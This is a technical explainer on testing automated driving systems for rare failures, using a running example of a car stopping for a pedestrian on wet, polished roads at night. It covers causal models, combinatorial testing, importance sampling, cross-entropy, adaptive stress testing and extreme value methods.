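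On a rainy night, with detection at 30 metres, the car fails once friction drops below 0.43. Wet asphalt has a friction of 0.5 when ordinary and 0.3 when fully polished, so the car fails on a surface only a little over a third of the way from ordinary to fully polished. By day, with detection at 45 metres, the limit is 0.26, so the car passes on a fully polished wet road but would fail on one slightly more slippery.

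On the rainy night with ordinary asphalt, the car fails above about 54 km/h, or if the detection distance drops from 30 metres to below 26.6, which a dirty lens might cause. The engineers place most of their tests just either side of such boundaries, because a small error in the model could change the predicted result there. A dry day with 40 metres to spare needs only a test or two, mainly to confirm that the model isn't badly wrong.

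### A test that can fail

To turn the description "rainy night, ordinary asphalt" into a test, the engineers have to specify where everything starts, what happens and what counts as a pass. Here, the car approaches at 50 km/h on a straight road, and a pedestrian steps out 70 metres ahead and stays there. If the pedestrian stepped out 15 metres ahead, the car couldn't stop even on a dry day, and the engineers would learn nothing about the effects of rain or darkness.

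The car passes the test if it stops before it reaches the pedestrian. The test also needs limits on how far a run can deviate from the specified conditions. On a wet road, each extra kilometre per hour adds about 0.9 metres to the stopping distance, so a run at 54 km/h could fail for a reason unrelated to the requirement. The engineers should discard such a run, whether or not the car passes.

Engineers can compare the result of each valid run with both the requirement and the model's prediction. If the car stops with half a metre to spare where the model predicted 3.4 metres, it has met the requirement, but the engineers need to investigate the model.

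They also have to choose values for continuous quantities such as speed and friction. Experts often pick a few representative values in advance. Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues object in *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling* (2023) that the right values depend on the rest of the scenario, since a speed worth testing on a straight road may not be worth testing in a sharp bend. In the running example, the critical friction is 0.43 on a rainy night and 0.26 on a rainy day, so no single "slippery" value suits both.

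They propose "semi-concrete" scenarios, which fix discrete choices such as the type of vehicle but leave continuous quantities as ranges. A program draws a value from each range when it creates the test. To evaluate this, they generated 50 faulty versions of an adaptive cruise control and counted how many each set of tests detected. In sets of 80 scenarios, values drawn at random from narrow ranges detected significantly more faults than the experts' fixed values. Sets of only 30 scenarios, with values drawn from the full ranges, detected about as many as the 80 with fixed values.

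The researchers had injected the faults, whereas ISO 21448 deals with cars in which nothing is broken, so the size of the advantage may be different for those cars. The method doesn't need a causal model, but one could improve it by providing a reason to have the program draw more values from near the boundary.

Birkemeyer and colleagues also built in a check that each scenario tests something. If no object entered the sensor's field of view within ten seconds, their program drew new values, up to 50 times. Without such a check, a set of tests can have a high pass rate because the road was empty in most of them.

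### An ODD written as a causal model

Causal model-based engineering, proposed in 2022, applies this derivation to a whole ODD. Engineers combine expert knowledge with data to specify the ODD as a structural causal model, then choose a target variable, such as whether a sensor detects an obstacle. They pick sets of conditions and calculate how strongly each set affects the target. The sets with the strongest effects become candidate tests.

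The calculation uses two of Pearl's counterfactual measures. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that, in a case where the condition and the failure both occurred, the failure would not have happened without the condition. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that, in a case where neither occurred, introducing the condition would have caused the failure.

In the running example, rain, night and polish each have a probability of necessity of 1, because removing any one of them prevents the collision. Necessity therefore can't rank them, and sufficiency is more useful. Adding rain to a dry encounter causes a collision only if it is also night and the road is polished, which is true about 1.5% of the time. Adding rain and night causes a collision 5% of the time, and adding all three always does. An engineer looking for the smallest set of conditions that reliably produces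 the collision would therefore choose all three.

The values with the strongest effects define concrete scenarios. For a simulator to run them, the model's variables have to match the parameters of a standard file format, such as OpenDRIVE for roads or OpenSCENARIO for moving objects. It is best to match them when building the model, because otherwise someone has to decide later what friction value a label such as "polished" stands for.

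The proposal leaves large problems open. Twenty conditions can form more than a million sets, even before anyone chooses values. Nobody has established how high a probability must be to justify testing a set, and neither measure accounts for how severe a collision would be. The workflow is reasonable, but the proposal included no experiment to show that it finds dangerous cases an experienced test engineer would miss.

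### Working back through the car's software

So far the derivation has treated the car as a few equations. MoSAFE, a method for analysing automated driving systems under ISO 21448, continues backwards through the car's components. The aim is to find the *weakest precondition* of a hazardous behaviour, the broadest set of inputs that would produce it. For the running example as a whole, the weakest precondition of a collision is that the detection distance is shorter than the stopping distance.

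In MoSAFE's main example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s and is meant to brake gently. If something interrupts the braking, the car can compensate by braking harder later, up to a limit. The equations of motion show that interruptions totalling less than about 1.97 seconds cannot cause a collision. At ten time steps per second, a collision therefore requires an interruption in at least 19 of the 150 steps in the approach.

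The planning software interrupts the braking only in steps when the tracking software has lost the vehicle. The tracker bridges short gaps in detection, so it never loses the vehicle for more steps than the object detector misses it. A collision of this kind therefore requires the detector to miss the vehicle in at least 19 of 150 frames. This condition is deliberately too broad, so that it includes every dangerous pattern of misses along with some harmless ones.

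A tester can check such a condition directly by deleting detections. MoSAFE's developers did this with a real driving software stack in a simulator. Their model predicted that the car would be safe with up to 16 consecutive missed frames. They ran 100 simulations for each number of missed frames from 23 to 27. The car never crashed with 23 missed frames, but it crashed in 17% of runs with 24 and in every run with 27. The predicted limit was conservative, mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible whenever the car lost sight of the vehicle. The 500 simulations took seven and a half hours on one desktop computer, and finding the same boundary without the model would probably have taken far longer.

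The derivation stops at the detector because it is a neural network, and nobody can calculate the full set of images that would make it miss a vehicle 19 times. MoSAFE uses statistics for this part instead. Engineers divide the driving conditions into groups by factors such as weather and vehicle type, then measure how often the dangerous pattern of misses occurs in each group.

MoSAFE goes further and argues that identifying triggering conditions, as ISO 21448 requires, may be neither feasible nor necessary. A network might miss a vehicle because of image noise or something in the background that nobody could describe. This is a fair objection to requiring a cause for every miss, and failure rates measured over well-chosen groups of tests may be enough to support a safety claim. But choosing the groups well requires some idea of the causes. An engineer who groups stopping tests by rain and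 darkness, but not by road surface, will get an average failure rate for rainy nights that doesn't hold for any individual road.

Other methods work backwards without equations. *AV-SLAF* (Lyu, Kou et al., 2025) combines a hazard analysis of the control system with trees of possible causes. Applied to autonomous port vehicles, this method produced 84 pairs, each linking a performance limitation to a condition that triggers it. These pairs are a good source of candidate tests, and finding them requires less data than building an SCM. But engineers still need an equation or a series of measurements to determine how much rain is too much.

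### Turning arrows into tests

The tests so far check whether the car meets its requirement. Engineers can also test the model's arrows. An arrow from rain to detection distance means that changing the amount of rain should change the distance. If the model has no arrow from the pedestrian's height to detection distance, the car should detect children from as far away as adults. If that test fails, either the car has a defect or the model is wrong.

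*Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (Clark, Prifling and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Causal Testing Framework, a systematic way to write such tests. Each test specifies a starting configuration, a change to it and the expected effect on some output. That effect can be an increase, a decrease, a change of an exact amount, or no change. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output of any single run, so the framework helps test simulations whose correct output is unknown.

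The framework can run the system twice, with and without the change, and compare the results. It can also estimate the effect from earlier runs made for another purpose, but this requires the causal graph because those runs are rarely a fair comparison.

Suppose the car detects children 3 metres later than adults in any light, and all the logged encounters took place in dry conditions. If 10% of the children and 35% of the adults in the log were out at night, the average detection distance is 55.5 metres for children and 54.75 for adults, so the car appears slightly better at detecting children. This comparison is misleading because night is a common cause, affecting both who is out and how far the car can see. If the engineers had drawn this path in the graph, the framework would find it and compare children with adults separately by day and by night, which would reveal the 3-metre deficit.

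Clark and colleagues tried the framework on three scientific models. One generates random lines and counts the polygons they form inside a window. In theory, the size of the window should not affect the number of polygons per unit of area, so the test checked that it had no effect. The estimate showed an effect when the window was small, which revealed that the theoretical rule applies only above a minimum window size. The same analysis also found a related discrepancy using a fifth of the data that conventional testing used to find it. On the second model, which simulates electrical activity in heart cells, the framework reproduced the conclusions of an earlier study.

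The third was Covasim, a simulator that several countries used for COVID-19 policy. Giving elderly people priority for vaccination should have reduced the number of people vaccinated. Instead, the simulator vaccinated nearly ten times as many people as there were in its population. The developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it. Finding this bug is probably the paper's most persuasive result, but it required new simulator runs, so it supports testing causal expectations in general rather than estimating effects from old data.

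The largest saving came from a different Covasim test, of how much a more transmissible virus would increase infections in each of 156 places. Conventional testing would have needed 9,360 runs, at one to two minutes each. The framework estimated all 156 effects from 4,680 existing runs with a typical error of about 5.5%, and it was nearly as accurate with about 200 runs. A simple regression that ignored the causal graph had an error of 20%.

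Two hundred runs may not always be enough to replace 9,360. The researchers knew that 200 were enough only because they had the full results for comparison. They also had to choose the form of the regression, which they did after varying the inputs one at a time to see how infections changed. An error of 5.5% is fine for ranking places by how badly the virus would affect them, but it might be too large for testing a car with 3.4 metres to spare.

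The estimates also depend on assumptions that the tester can't fully check using the old runs. The graph has to include every common cause that matters, and the data have to satisfy *positivity*, meaning that the runs include every configuration the tester wants to compare. If the log has no children at night, a regression will still produce an estimate for them, but only by extrapolating from the daytime pattern.

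In 2022, the framework could not handle interactions or missing variables. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, from 2025, added support for both and tried it on three requirements for CARLA, a driving simulator. It handles interactions by adding a term to the regression that lets the effect of one variable depend on another. In the running example, a regression without such a term would put the loss from polish at 2.9 metres, an average over wet and dry encounters that is not correct for either.

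When a variable wasn't recorded, it uses an *instrument*. Suppose a tester wants to know how water depth affects stopping distance, but temperature affects both and nobody recorded it. The sprinklers can serve as the instrument. If turning them up one notch deepens the water by 2 millimetres and lengthens the stopping distance by 3 metres, each millimetre adds 1.5 metres. This works only if the sprinklers affect stopping distance through water depth alone, nobody adjusted them according to the temperature, and each millimetre adds the same amount. Even then, instruments tend to give less precise estimates than ordinary adjustment.

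Most researchers have used causal methods after testing rather than before. Ma and Eisty (2026) reviewed 27 studies in *Applications of Causality in Software Testing*. Eight used causal inference to design tests. Seventeen used it to interpret results and 17 to debug, with many doing both.

### What it means to cover a causal model

Test engineers report coverage, the share of some list that their tests have exercised. Several such lists can be drawn from a causal model. The easiest to complete is the list of arrows, where each arrow needs a test that changes the cause and checks the effect. The list of paths is harder to complete. Rain affects the margin through both detection distance and friction, so a test in which rain only blurs the camera image covers only one of the two paths.

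A stricter criterion covers every combination of inputs to each equation. In the running example, four tests are enough for that:

- a dry day on ordinary asphalt (+40.7 metres)
- a dry night on polished asphalt (+24.0)
- a rainy day on polished asphalt (+5.2)
- a rainy night on ordinary asphalt (+3.4)

These four tests include every combination of any two of the conditions rain, night and polish. The car passes all four, so a team that recorded only passes and failures could report full pairwise coverage and miss the failure.

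The outcome is different if the team also records detection distance and friction. The rainy-night test shows that detection drops to 30 metres, and the test on polished asphalt on a rainy day shows that friction drops to 0.3. Putting those two numbers into the margin equation gives −9.8 metres, so the team can predict the failure before running a fifth test to confirm it. The prediction relies on the model's assumptions that polish doesn't affect detection and darkness doesn't affect friction. As a general rule, intermediate variables seem worth recording even when they aren't part of the requirement.

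None of these criteria involves the size of the margin, so engineers also need tests near each boundary. The criteria also measure coverage only of the model, so a test suite that meets them can still miss parts of the ODD that the model left out.

### How the derivation goes wrong

The most obvious danger is dropping a variable that matters. Suppose the engineers drop air temperature because they see no path from it to the margin, but on cold mornings the camera lens mists over. Testers usually leave a dropped variable at a default value, such as 20 °C. Every test then takes place in mild weather, so running more tests will not reveal the problem.

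Engineers can take the easy precaution of letting the dropped variables vary at random instead of fixing them. If the lens mists over at one in ten of the temperatures drawn, 30 tests have a 96% chance of including at least one misted lens. The engineers would see an unexplained short detection distance and could look for the reason. Random variation makes individual results noisier, and it helps only with variables that somebody listed before dropping them.

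The other common problem is a condition that the simulator can't fully set. In some simulators, rain may change what the camera sees without making the road more slippery. A test of rain at night on a polished road would then combine a detection distance of 30 metres with the friction of a dry, polished road, 0.7. The car would stop with 9 metres to spare, and the one combination that fails on the road would be recorded as a pass.

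A tester who sets the friction to 0.3 by hand can test whether the car stops at that friction, but not whether rain and polish produce it. The friction figure has to come from measurements on a real road. Ma and Eisty list a related assumption, which recurs across the studies they reviewed, that an intervention in a test corresponds to a meaningful change in the causal model and has no unintended side effects.

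Even a setting that exists may not do what it appears to. In CARLA, pedestrians move at random even when the tester reuses the same random seed, and the simulator can create fewer of them than requested if they get in each other's way. By default, it doesn't record how many it created. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* points out that testers therefore need repeated runs to study a configuration's effect, and the runs in that study took about 13 minutes each on average. For safety tests, measuring the conditions during the run is better than trusting the configuration file. For example, a run in which the friction under the tyres was 0.7 did not test wet, polished asphalt, even if the scenario was labelled that way.

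## Finding rare combinations of conditions that matter

The failure in the running example needs three ordinary conditions at once. Out of 10,000 pedestrian encounters, about 1,000 happen in the rain, 3,000 at night and 500 on polished asphalt, but only about 19 combine all three.

A causal model helps mainly with combinations of conditions, because it can only combine variables that somebody put into it. Everyone has already thought of rain, night and polish individually, and the difficulty is the number of ways to combine them. A diesel spill is a different kind of rare condition. It is hard to think of, but once it is on the list, a few runs will show what it does.

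Driving data don't solve either problem. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies of corner cases and describes collecting real-world data as risky, costly and insufficient to cover rare but critical scenarios.

### Probability, severity and exposure

Most rare combinations are harmless, so engineers need a way to decide which ones matter. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) uses the ISO definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers also have to account for exposure, meaning how often the system is in a position where the condition could harm it.

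In the example, a car with one pedestrian encounter a week would meet the failing combination about once in ten years, while a fleet with 1,000 encounters a day would meet it nearly twice a day. The severity follows from the safety margin. On a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a car that needs 9.8 metres more to stop than it has hits the pedestrian at about 27 km/h, and a car that is one metre short hits at about 9 km/h.

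The combination that most deserves attention may be one the car passes. On a rainy night on ordinary asphalt, the car stops with 3.4 metres to spare, and this combination is 19 times as common as the failing one. If a dirty lens eliminated that margin, the failure rate would rise from 0.19% of encounters to 3.7%.

### Testing every combination of a few conditions

Combinatorial testing, or *t-way* testing, is the standard way to look for failures that occur only when several conditions are combined. The tester chooses a small number $t$ and builds a set of tests in which every combination of values of any $t$ conditions appears at least once. When $t = 2$, this is called pairwise testing.

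The number of tests stays manageable because each test covers many combinations at once. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has $10^{20}$ possible settings. One tool covers all pairs of values in 180 tests, and about 20,000 tests would cover all combinations of four values.

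How many conditions tests need to combine depends on how many it takes to cause real failures. Kuhn and colleagues examined 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of conditions would have revealed 97% of the flaws, and no failure needed more than four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures. No failure in any of these systems needed more than six.

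The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* recommends testing all four-way to six-way combinations, but says this can't guarantee finding every defect. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* applies the idea to driving, describing a fatal crash as a combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car. It also cites an experiment by Klück and colleagues (2023) in which three-way tests found every type of fault in a driving function, while search-based and random tests sometimes missed some.

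There are reasons to be careful about applying the rule to cars. The counts include only failures that somebody had found and diagnosed, and a failure that needs nine conditions is much less likely to appear in a bug database. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the approach may work less well for real-time software or software that depends on sequences of events, and automated cars run this kind of software.

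Driving failures seem to involve interactions between conditions. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found that failures in simulated driving rarely came from one extreme factor. Some occurred at long distances and modest speeds, which a tester looking for extreme values would be unlikely to try.

Covering every pair of conditions is not enough to guarantee finding the failure in the running example, since the four tests in the previous section covered every pair and missed it. With 1 for a condition that is present and 0 for one that is absent, in the order rain, night, polish, those tests are 000, 011, 101 and 110. The only other set of four that covers every pair is 001, 010, 100 and 111, which includes the failing combination. So whether a pairwise tool finds the failure depends on which set it generates.

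In recent driving work, *WM-Cov* (2026) measures coverage of only single conditions and pairs, while *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) allows two-way or three-way coverage. Covering three-way combinations would often take few extra tests. With 20 yes-or-no conditions, Kuhn and colleagues' rule of thumb gives roughly 16 to 24 tests for all three-way combinations, compared with about a million tests for every possible combination of the 20 conditions.

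A causal model can justify the choice of $t$. In the example's model, three conditions have a path to the margin, so $t = 3$ covers every combination of them. But one test per combination is enough only if the car behaves the same way every time. If it fails one time in five on a polished road on a rainy night, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the problem. The tests also don't show how often a failing combination occurs on the road.

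### What a shared cause does to the odds

If rain, night and polish were independent, their probabilities would simply multiply:

$$0.10 \times 0.30 \times 0.05 = 0.0015$$

But winter makes both rain and darkness more likely. The model therefore calculates the probability separately for winter and for the rest of the year, then adds the two:

$$0.05 \times (0.25 \times 0.22 \times 0.48 + 0.75 \times 0.06 \times 0.24) = 0.00186$$

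The true figure is 24% higher. The failing combination also occurs in 0.53% of winter encounters but only 0.07% of encounters in other seasons. A company that ran its pilot from spring to autumn would see less than 40% of the year-round failure rate, even if it drove enough to measure the rate for those months perfectly.

Here too, seeing rain and making it rain give different failure rates. The car fails in 1.86% of encounters in which it happens to rain, but in 1.5% of encounters when the tester switches rain on. If a tester measures the 1.5% in a simulator and multiplies it by the 10% of encounters that are rainy, the result is 0.0015. This is the same answer as assuming independence, even though the tester never stated that assumption.

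### Drawing rare conditions more often

So far the failure probability could be calculated by arithmetic, because the failing combination was already known from the model. When nobody knows that combination in advance, or when the car's behaviour varies from run to run, the tester has to estimate the probability by simulation.

The plain approach draws conditions at their natural frequencies and counts failures. With $N$ runs and a failure probability $p$, the relative standard error is

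$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

For $p = 0.00186$, getting this down to 10% takes about 53,700 runs. The number grows quickly for rarer events and tighter estimates. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event to within 1% takes 10 million samples, according to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019). In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), roughly 800 million runs of a simple intersection simulation over three weeks yielded about 5,000 failures. At 13 minutes a run, the average in the CARLA study described earlier, 800 million runs would take one machine about 20,000 years.

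*Importance sampling* draws the rare conditions more often and then corrects for having done so. Let $P(x)$ be the true probability of a set of conditions $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability with which the tester draws it. The failure probability is

$$p = \sum_{x \text{ fails}} P(x) = \sum_{x \text{ fails}} Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The second form is an average over runs drawn from $Q$, in which each failure counts as $P(x)/Q(x)$ instead of 1. Suppose the tester draws rain, night and polish independently, each with probability 0.5. The failing combination then occurs in one run in eight, and each failure counts as $0.00186 / 0.125 = 0.0149$. If 88 of 700 runs fail, the estimate is $88 \times 0.0149 / 700$, or about 0.0019.

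The relative variance is now $(1 - 0.125)/(0.125N) = 7/N$, so a 10% relative standard error takes only 700 runs.

This correction works because sampling rain more often changes the equation for rain but does not change the equations for detection distance and friction. The car behaves the same way on a rainy night on polished asphalt whether that combination arose by chance or the tester chose it. If the tester also weakened the brakes to get more failures, the weights would give the wrong answer, because they correct only for the conditions.

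Leaving a variable out of the weights can cause a similar error. Suppose rain is more common in winter, when pedestrians also wear darker coats and the car detects them later. Rain on the road would then tend to coincide with dark coats, but rain that the tester switches on would not. The tester would have to sample the season too and include it in the weights.

The weights also have to account for the shared cause. If a tester calculated $P(x)$ as if the conditions were independent, the weight would be 0.012 and the estimate would converge to 0.0015, an error that more runs would not correct.

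If there are three yes-or-no conditions and the car always behaves the same way, eight runs, rather than 700, are enough to test every combination. The probability of failure is then the sum of the probabilities of the combinations that fail. Importance sampling becomes useful when there are too many combinations to try each one, but it is also easy to do badly in those cases.

Suppose the example had 17 more conditions, each present in 10% of encounters, independent of everything else and irrelevant to stopping. If the tester didn't know they were irrelevant and drew all 20 with probability 0.5, the weights would vary so much that reaching a 10% error would take about 3.6 million runs, 67 times as many as plain simulation. If the tester left those 17 at their natural frequencies, it would take 700 runs, the same as without them. Knowing which conditions have a path to the requirement therefore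 matters more here than it does for choosing individual tests. It may also help with high-dimensional scenario spaces, which practitioners in *From Research to Practice* (2026) named as a key limitation of rare-event methods.

### When the proposal misses a failure

Statisticians call $Q$ the *proposal*. The best possible proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they really occur. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that such a proposal would make the estimate exact, but that constructing it requires the probability the tester is trying to find.

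A proposal based on a wrong guess can be worse than using none. Suppose the tester believes that only rain and darkness matter, draws each of them half the time, and draws polished asphalt in one run in 1,000. The failing combination then comes up on average once in 4,000 runs. A batch of 1,000 runs has a 78% chance of containing no failures, so the estimate and its estimated standard error will usually both be zero. If one failure turns up, its weight is 7.4 and the estimate jumps to four times the true value.

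*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to harmful outputs from language models, calls this problem *under-coverage*. It can occur even when the proposal produces many more failures than plain simulation, because those failures may all be of one kind. A car might fail both on wet, polished roads at night and in low sun on dry days. A tester who samples only rainy nights would get many failures and a stable estimate, but would miss every failure in low sun.

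One precaution is to draw some runs at natural frequencies. If 10% of runs come from the true distribution, and the weights account for the mixture, no weight can exceed 10. An unexpected failure also has at least a tenth of the chance of appearing that it would have in plain simulation. Drawing these runs makes sampling somewhat less efficient, but it seems worthwhile whenever the causal model is uncertain, which is nearly always.

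### Building the search in stages

The *cross-entropy method* builds the proposal in rounds. The tester runs a batch of simulations, keeps those with the smallest margins, adjusts the proposal so that similar conditions come up more often, and repeats. The tester then runs a final batch from the finished proposal and weights the results to get the estimate.

In the running example, 1,000 runs at natural frequencies would contain about 37 on rainy nights and three on rainy days on polished asphalt. These 40 runs have the smallest margins. All of them are in the rain, 92% are at night and 12% are on polished asphalt. If the next round draws the conditions at those rates, about one run in nine will fail, compared with one in 540. (The tester should still keep some dry runs.)

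O'Kelly and colleagues tried this on a simulation of six vehicles on a stretch of Interstate 80 in California. The random inputs included the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, along with 404 numbers that describe how the other drivers behave, learned from recordings of real traffic. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. These are the results for one driving system at the strictest threshold:

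| Method | Runs for the estimate | Dangerous runs per million | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Plain simulation | 100,000 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

For the same 100,000 runs, the cross-entropy method reduced the standard error by more than a third, but it had first used 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) to learn the proposal. Plain simulation with those 500,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 5, so for a single estimate of this system, learning the proposal used more runs than it saved.

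The cross-entropy method did better with a second system, which relied on a camera and took about 15 times as long to simulate. Learning the proposal took 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, and dangerous events came up as much as 18 times as often as in plain simulation. At the strictest threshold, the standard error fell from 46 to 18 per million, with 50,000 runs for each estimate. However, all four cross-entropy estimates were lower than the plain ones, by between a third and a little over a half. Because the four thresholds overlap, a single chance error could explain all four differences, but so could under-coverage.

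The finished proposal placed the surrounding vehicles so that they boxed in the test car, and made those behind it 20% faster. It also produced many sideswipes, partly because the researchers measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which gives lower values for side impacts than for front or rear ones. Search methods are good at exploiting such details, so the definition of the safety margin needs as much care as the probabilities.

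*Splitting*, also called subset simulation, divides one rare event into several less rare ones. In the example, 10% of encounters, the rainy ones, have a margin below 20 metres. Of those, 37.2%, the ones at night, have a margin below 4 metres. Of the rainy night encounters, 5% have a negative margin. Multiplying the three gives a probability of 0.00186 for a negative margin. If the tester could draw independent runs at each stage, about 3,000 per stage, or 9,000 in total, would be enough for a 10% error.

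In practice, the tester produces runs for each later stage by slightly changing runs that passed the previous threshold and keeping the changed versions that still pass. These runs resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs. The tester doesn't need to specify a proposal distribution, but the method can miss a failure if the runs leading to it look safe at the first threshold and are discarded. *From Research to Practice* describes a version for driving that learns its scenario distribution from real-world data, and the practitioners consulted for the paper already used similar techniques.

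*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) searches for the most likely way to make the system fail. A learning algorithm disturbs the simulation at every time step and receives a penalty for each improbable disturbance. If the run ends without a collision, it receives another penalty, which increases with how far apart the vehicles stayed.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied AST to a commercial self-driving truck system in simulation. A vehicle cut in front of the truck while AST added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Plain simulation found no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. After training on 1,000 runs, AST caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs.

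The 94.6% measures how well the search finds failures, not how safe the truck is. By the rule from the first section, 2,000 runs without a failure mean the truck's failure rate is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, if the assumed errors are realistic. Nearly all the failures AST found followed one pattern. A second method, which trained a generative model on the most dangerous runs, produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and much more probable. Four of the nine were unavoidable even with full braking, but the planning software could have avoided the other five.

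AST's collision rate doesn't measure how often the truck would fail on the road. It would make sense to use a search like this to find failures, then build a proposal distribution around them to estimate how often they occur.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory estimates the probability of events that haven't happened yet from the most extreme events that have. For a car, it can estimate the probability of a collision from near misses.

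The usual procedure sets a threshold, such as a margin of 5 metres, and looks at how far below it each near miss fell. Under broad conditions, if the threshold is extreme enough, the probability of falling more than $y$ metres below it is approximately

$$\left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ determines how quickly the tail thins out. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$.

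The answer depends heavily on $\xi$. Suppose 1% of encounters have a margin below a threshold of 5 metres, and these margins are 1 metre below it on average. A collision requires a margin 5 metres below the threshold.

| $\xi$ | Near misses that become collisions | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.013% | one in 780,000 encounters |
| 0 | 0.67% | one in 15,000 |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | one in 5,800 |

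With 100 near misses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1, so a single log could be consistent with all three rows.

The method also assumes that the encounters are independent, that conditions stay stable and that collisions arise in the same way as near misses. The last assumption fails in the running example. Suppose a developer collects data in a district without polished roads, where margins on rainy nights vary around 3.4 metres with a standard deviation of half a metre. Extrapolation would put a collision almost seven standard deviations away, so the developer would expect almost none. The car then fails every time on the polished asphalt in the next district. Engineers can reduce this problem by fitting a separate tail to each combination of causes, but then each tail has less data.

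### Explaining a rare failure

None of the three conditions in the example is extreme. *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events* (Haghighat and Janzing, 2026) observes that most work on causal models of rare events concerns extreme values, although an event can be rare without being extreme. The paper proposes a way to explain individual rare events and check the explanations.

A *causal pathway* is a graph of events that leads from one or more root causes to the event in need of explanation. Its author commits to the claim that something unusual happened at the root causes and that everything after them behaved normally. One of their scores measures how far the root causes $S$ account for the target event $t$:

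$$E = 1 - \frac{\ln P(t \mid do(S))}{\ln P(t)}$$

The score is 1 if forcing the root causes guarantees the event, and 0 if forcing them makes no difference. For the collision in the running example, rain alone scores 0.33, because forcing rain raises the probability of failure from 0.186% to 1.5%. Rain and polish together score 0.81, and adding night brings the score to 1. An investigator might reasonably name rain and polish as the root causes and treat night as context, since almost a third of encounters happen at night.

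Context can't be left out just because it is common. The paper has an abstract example that can be adapted to driving. Suppose a pedestrian is nearby half the time. The car always drives at full speed when the road is clear, but only once in 1,000 times when a pedestrian is near, and a collision requires both full speed and a pedestrian. In the logs, only about 0.1% of full-speed cases end in a collision, so full speed looks harmless. If a software fault forced the car to drive at full speed, it would have a collision half the time. An explanation of the collision therefore has to include the pedestrian, even though pedestrians are often nearby.

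Data can show that an explanation of this kind is wrong. If the investigator claims that rain and polish made the road too slippery, wet, polished roads should usually be that slippery. If a survey finds that only 2% of them are, the score for rain and polish falls from 0.81 to 0.50, and the investigator should look for something else that reduced the friction. More generally, a pathway is suspect if it passes through an event much rarer than the events that supposedly caused it.

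Haghighat and Janzing also use the score to check whether an explanation is consistent with its author's beliefs. They asked a language model to explain how an imaginary man became homeless, then asked it separately for the probability of each step. In the explanation, schizophrenia led to lost jobs, then eviction, then a lack of family support, and finally life on the streets. The model gave only a 5% probability that eviction would lead to the lack of family support, and the whole explanation scored about 0.29. Schizophrenia would better explain the lack of family support, so linking the two directly would improve the explanation.

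A high score doesn't prove an explanation, because the calculation assumes that the causal graph is correct. Calculating the score may be most useful for safety testing because it requires an investigator to list which parts of the car and the road behaved normally. Other people can then test those parts one at a time.

### When the probabilities are guesses

All these calculations depend on how often the conditions occur, and for rare conditions those frequencies are often little better than guesses. This is a serious problem, and more simulations or better error bounds don't solve it. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), for instance, proposes an estimator with guarantees for a limited number of samples. Such guarantees account for random sampling error, but they don't help if the calculation assumes that 5% of roads are polished and the true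 share is 9%.

Engineers can at least report a range, like the one derived from the survey of 200 road sections. With importance sampling, this takes little extra computation, because changing the assumed share of polished roads changes only the weights. A reviewer who thinks 9% is more realistic than 5% can multiply the weight of each failure by 1.8 and get a new estimate from the same 700 runs. The new estimate becomes unreliable if the reviewer's probabilities favour conditions that the proposal distribution rarely drew.

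Another option is to overestimate the sensor errors deliberately. Warner and colleagues assumed the largest errors that a specification would allow for the truck's sensors, and argued that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe. This avoids an expensive measurement, but it relies on smaller errors always being safer. Their error model is also symmetrical around zero, although they acknowledge that real sensor errors are skewed. A sensor's errors could therefore be of an acceptable size but consistently in one direction.

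When engineers have no basis for estimating even a range for how often a combination occurs, they can rank combinations by severity. They may not know how often pedestrians step out where diesel has been spilled, but the margin equation still applies. If diesel reduces friction to 0.15, the car hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h on a dry day and 40 km/h on a rainy night. The failure on wet, polished asphalt at night, where the car hits the pedestrian at 27 km/h, ranks between the two. A ranking based only on severity will put some extremely unlikely combinations near the top, so it should include only conditions that can occur together within the ODD.

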